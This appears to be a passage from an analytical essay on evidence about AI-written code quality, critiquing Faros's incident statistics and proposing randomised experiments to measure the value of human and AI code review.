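Faros sells software that tracks how companies use AI for coding and enforces rules about it, so it benefits if customers worry about AI-written code. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters with the lowest AI use to the two with the highest. From the low-use to the high-use quarters, incidents per pull request (PR) rose 242.7%, monthly incidents rose 57.9%, and bugs per PR rose 28.7%. PRs merged without review by either a person or an AI rose 31.3%.

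The first two figures don't fit together if they describe the same teams as a whole. Incidents would have grown to 1.579 times their old number and incidents per PR to 3.427 times, so the number of PRs would have had to fall by more than half:

$$\frac{1.579}{3.427} \approx 0.46$$

Yet Faros also reports that each developer merged 16.2% more PRs. Different measures may come from different teams. Averaging percentage changes can also produce a very large figure. Suppose one team goes from one incident per 100 PRs to six, a rise of 500%, and another goes from ten to nine, a fall of 10%. The average rise is 245%, although the two teams' combined incidents rose only 36%, from 11 to 15.

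Faros first described its result as a tripled probability that a merged PR causes an incident. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Faros now says the figure is "a ratio, not a probability", because one PR can be linked to several incidents. Some of Faros's other numbers have been misquoted. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), Osmani warns readers about Faros's commercial interest but writes that the defect rate per developer went from 9% to 54%. Faros measured 9% and 54% as increases in that rate, in two separate reports with different sets of customers.

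A more serious problem is that Faros has no comparison group. Teams mostly used more AI in the later quarters, so the results also include the effects of anything else that changed over the two years, such as staff cuts, growth in users or better recording of incidents. Faros published only measures with a statistically significant link to AI use, so measures that did not change are missing. PRs also became 51.3% larger while bugs per PR rose by less, so bugs per line of code may have fallen.

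The data are still a reasonable warning about what happens when teams write more code than they can review. The median time in review rose 441.5%. But AI reviewed only a quarter of PRs, and agents opened fewer than 1% on their own initiative. These teams worked very differently from the Claude Code team, so their results are weak evidence about a process in which AI reviews everything.

Faros disputes the 2025 report from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. DORA concluded from surveys that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, so good engineering practices offer some protection. Faros's data showed the same deterioration in well-run teams. Neither result is conclusive, because DORA's surveys depend on what developers notice and Faros can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over time.

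Measures that divide by the number of PRs have another weakness, because code activity has grown faster than what users receive. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If merged changes rose to 2.8 times their earlier number and releases to 1.3 times, and the share of changes reverted stayed the same, there would be about 2.2 times as many reverts per release. A freeCodeCamp handbook cites similar data from CircleCI. Work on feature branches rose 59% in a year, while the median team's activity on the main branch, from which companies release software, fell 7%.

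### Faults that nobody reverts

Developers rarely revert code for being wasteful or hard to maintain. Tran and colleagues compared functions written mostly by AI with functions written mostly by people. By the end of the year, the AI-written functions had about 5% more growth in their use of computing power and 8% more in memory use. AI-written code used loops about twice as often and relied less on Google's optimised libraries. It also produced 15% more warnings about dependencies between parts of the program. Some of this is easy to improve. In a test on 50 functions, telling the model about specific inefficiencies cut the relevant warnings by 11.1%.

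Poor design can also build up through changes that each work correctly. Suppose the online shop's agents write separate retry code for payments, refunds, vouchers and subscriptions. When the provider changes how it handles keys, somebody has to find and fix all four copies, and missing one could bring back the double charges. The incident would then count against that later change, although a year of duplicated code caused it.

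The evidence is mixed on whether AI tools make code harder to maintain. He et al. cite an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, in which open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor became more complex over time. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it.

Security faults can stay hidden even longer. One bug in paddo's logs let one user read another's files, but the software would have worked normally for every honest user. The vulnerabilities in SecPRBench also came from changes that had already merged. A count of this autumn's reverts can't include flaws that attackers or researchers will find next year.

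*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) offers an indirect measure of how well developers understand their code, which reverts and incidents don't measure. Its data come from the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted PRs as they had left on PRs in early 2024. On other PRs the figure was 46%, so the fall isn't limited to code known to be AI-assisted. Reviewers may also comment less because changes are longer and more repetitive, or because an AI reviewer has already made the obvious points.

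### Does anyone need to understand the whole program?

The Claude Code team thinks nobody needs a complete mental model of its codebase because a developer can ask Claude to explain whichever part matters at the moment. Wang likewise says that whether a person read the code is "an imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong and which check should catch it.

Ronacher wants to understand the code he ships well enough to explain it under pressure, without first asking a model. He concedes that many large systems were already too big for one person to understand, and that engineers often diagnosed them as doctors diagnose patients. But in well-designed systems, he writes, some engineers always knew which parts everything else depended on and which changes were safe.

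In *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, the anonymous blogger claudenews (2026) points out that managing without a complete mental model most of the time is different from never needing one. The blogger also asks how a team would notice a confident but wrong explanation of code when Claude wrote both.

Osmani raised a similar worry in June, four months before he co-wrote Anthropic's account of its process. He warned in *Agentic Code Review* that if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and a third judges the result, people may end up with "borrowed confidence" in code that nobody understood. He considers it impossible for people to read every line at the current volume, but he wants them to keep responsibility for dangerous changes and for deciding what to build. He also suggests that agents attach a record of what they intended and which alternatives they rejected,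 so that reviewers don't have to reconstruct that reasoning.

Another objection is that people also learn from review. *The Greenfield Privilege*, a reviewer's essay, argues that calls to end code review come mostly from vendors and from new projects where no one is teaching anyone else.

Anthropic is probably right that no one person needs to understand a whole large program, but that is a weak argument against having someone who understands each critical part. Suppose the shop's payments fail one Saturday and Claude's explanation repeats the false assumption that caused the failure. Someone who knows how the payment provider treats repeated keys could spot the mistake. Without that person, the shop may spend hours on the wrong repair. Because such failures are rare, a team could go years without this knowledge and see no change in its revert rate.

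### How to measure the effect of review

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials at Meta of a tool that turned reviewers' comments into proposed fixes. The trials were designed to measure time rather than faults. When reviewers could see the fixes, reviews took longer because the reviewers felt responsible for checking them too. When Meta showed the fixes to the code's authors but collapsed them for reviewers, the slowdown disappeared.

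Meta's later system for AI-assisted self-review had no such test. According to *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), Meta rolled it out gradually to people who opted in and tracked the defects attributed to their changes. People who volunteer may be more careful than others, so a low number of defects wouldn't show that the tool works.

To isolate the effect of review, a company could randomly assign suitable changes to one of four groups: tests only, tests with AI review, tests with human review, or tests with both. The model writing the code, the tests and the release process would have to be the same in all four groups. Each change would count in its original group even if someone later gave it an extra review. Otherwise, the changes that worried people most would move into the groups with human review. The group with only tests should exclude risky code such as payments.

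If 2% of changes normally need a revert, the experiment would need about 21,000 changes per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.4% at the usual significance level. Anthropic's monorepo merges more than 30,000 changes a day, so it could supply all four groups in three days. The main burden would be human review. At ten minutes each, the 42,000 changes in the two groups with human review would take 7,000 hours.

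The company should follow the changes for at least a year and also count incidents, follow-up fixes and features disabled using feature flags. Engineers who don't know which group each change belongs to could inspect a random sample for security flaws and poor design. To measure whether the code gradually deteriorates and developers lose their understanding of it, the company would have to randomly assign whole teams or repositories to groups, since changes to the same code affect each other. At the end, it could ask developers from each group to extend the code and diagnose a planted fault without AI.

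Companies could learn a good deal from simpler comparisons. When Meta relaxed RADAR's limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, the changes between those levels became eligible to skip human review. Comparing incidents in that band before and after would be much fairer than comparing RADAR's changes with all others, but Adams and colleagues report only overall figures. The Claude Code team could also have a person review a random 2% of the changes that now get only AI review. That would show how often people find serious faults that Claude missed.
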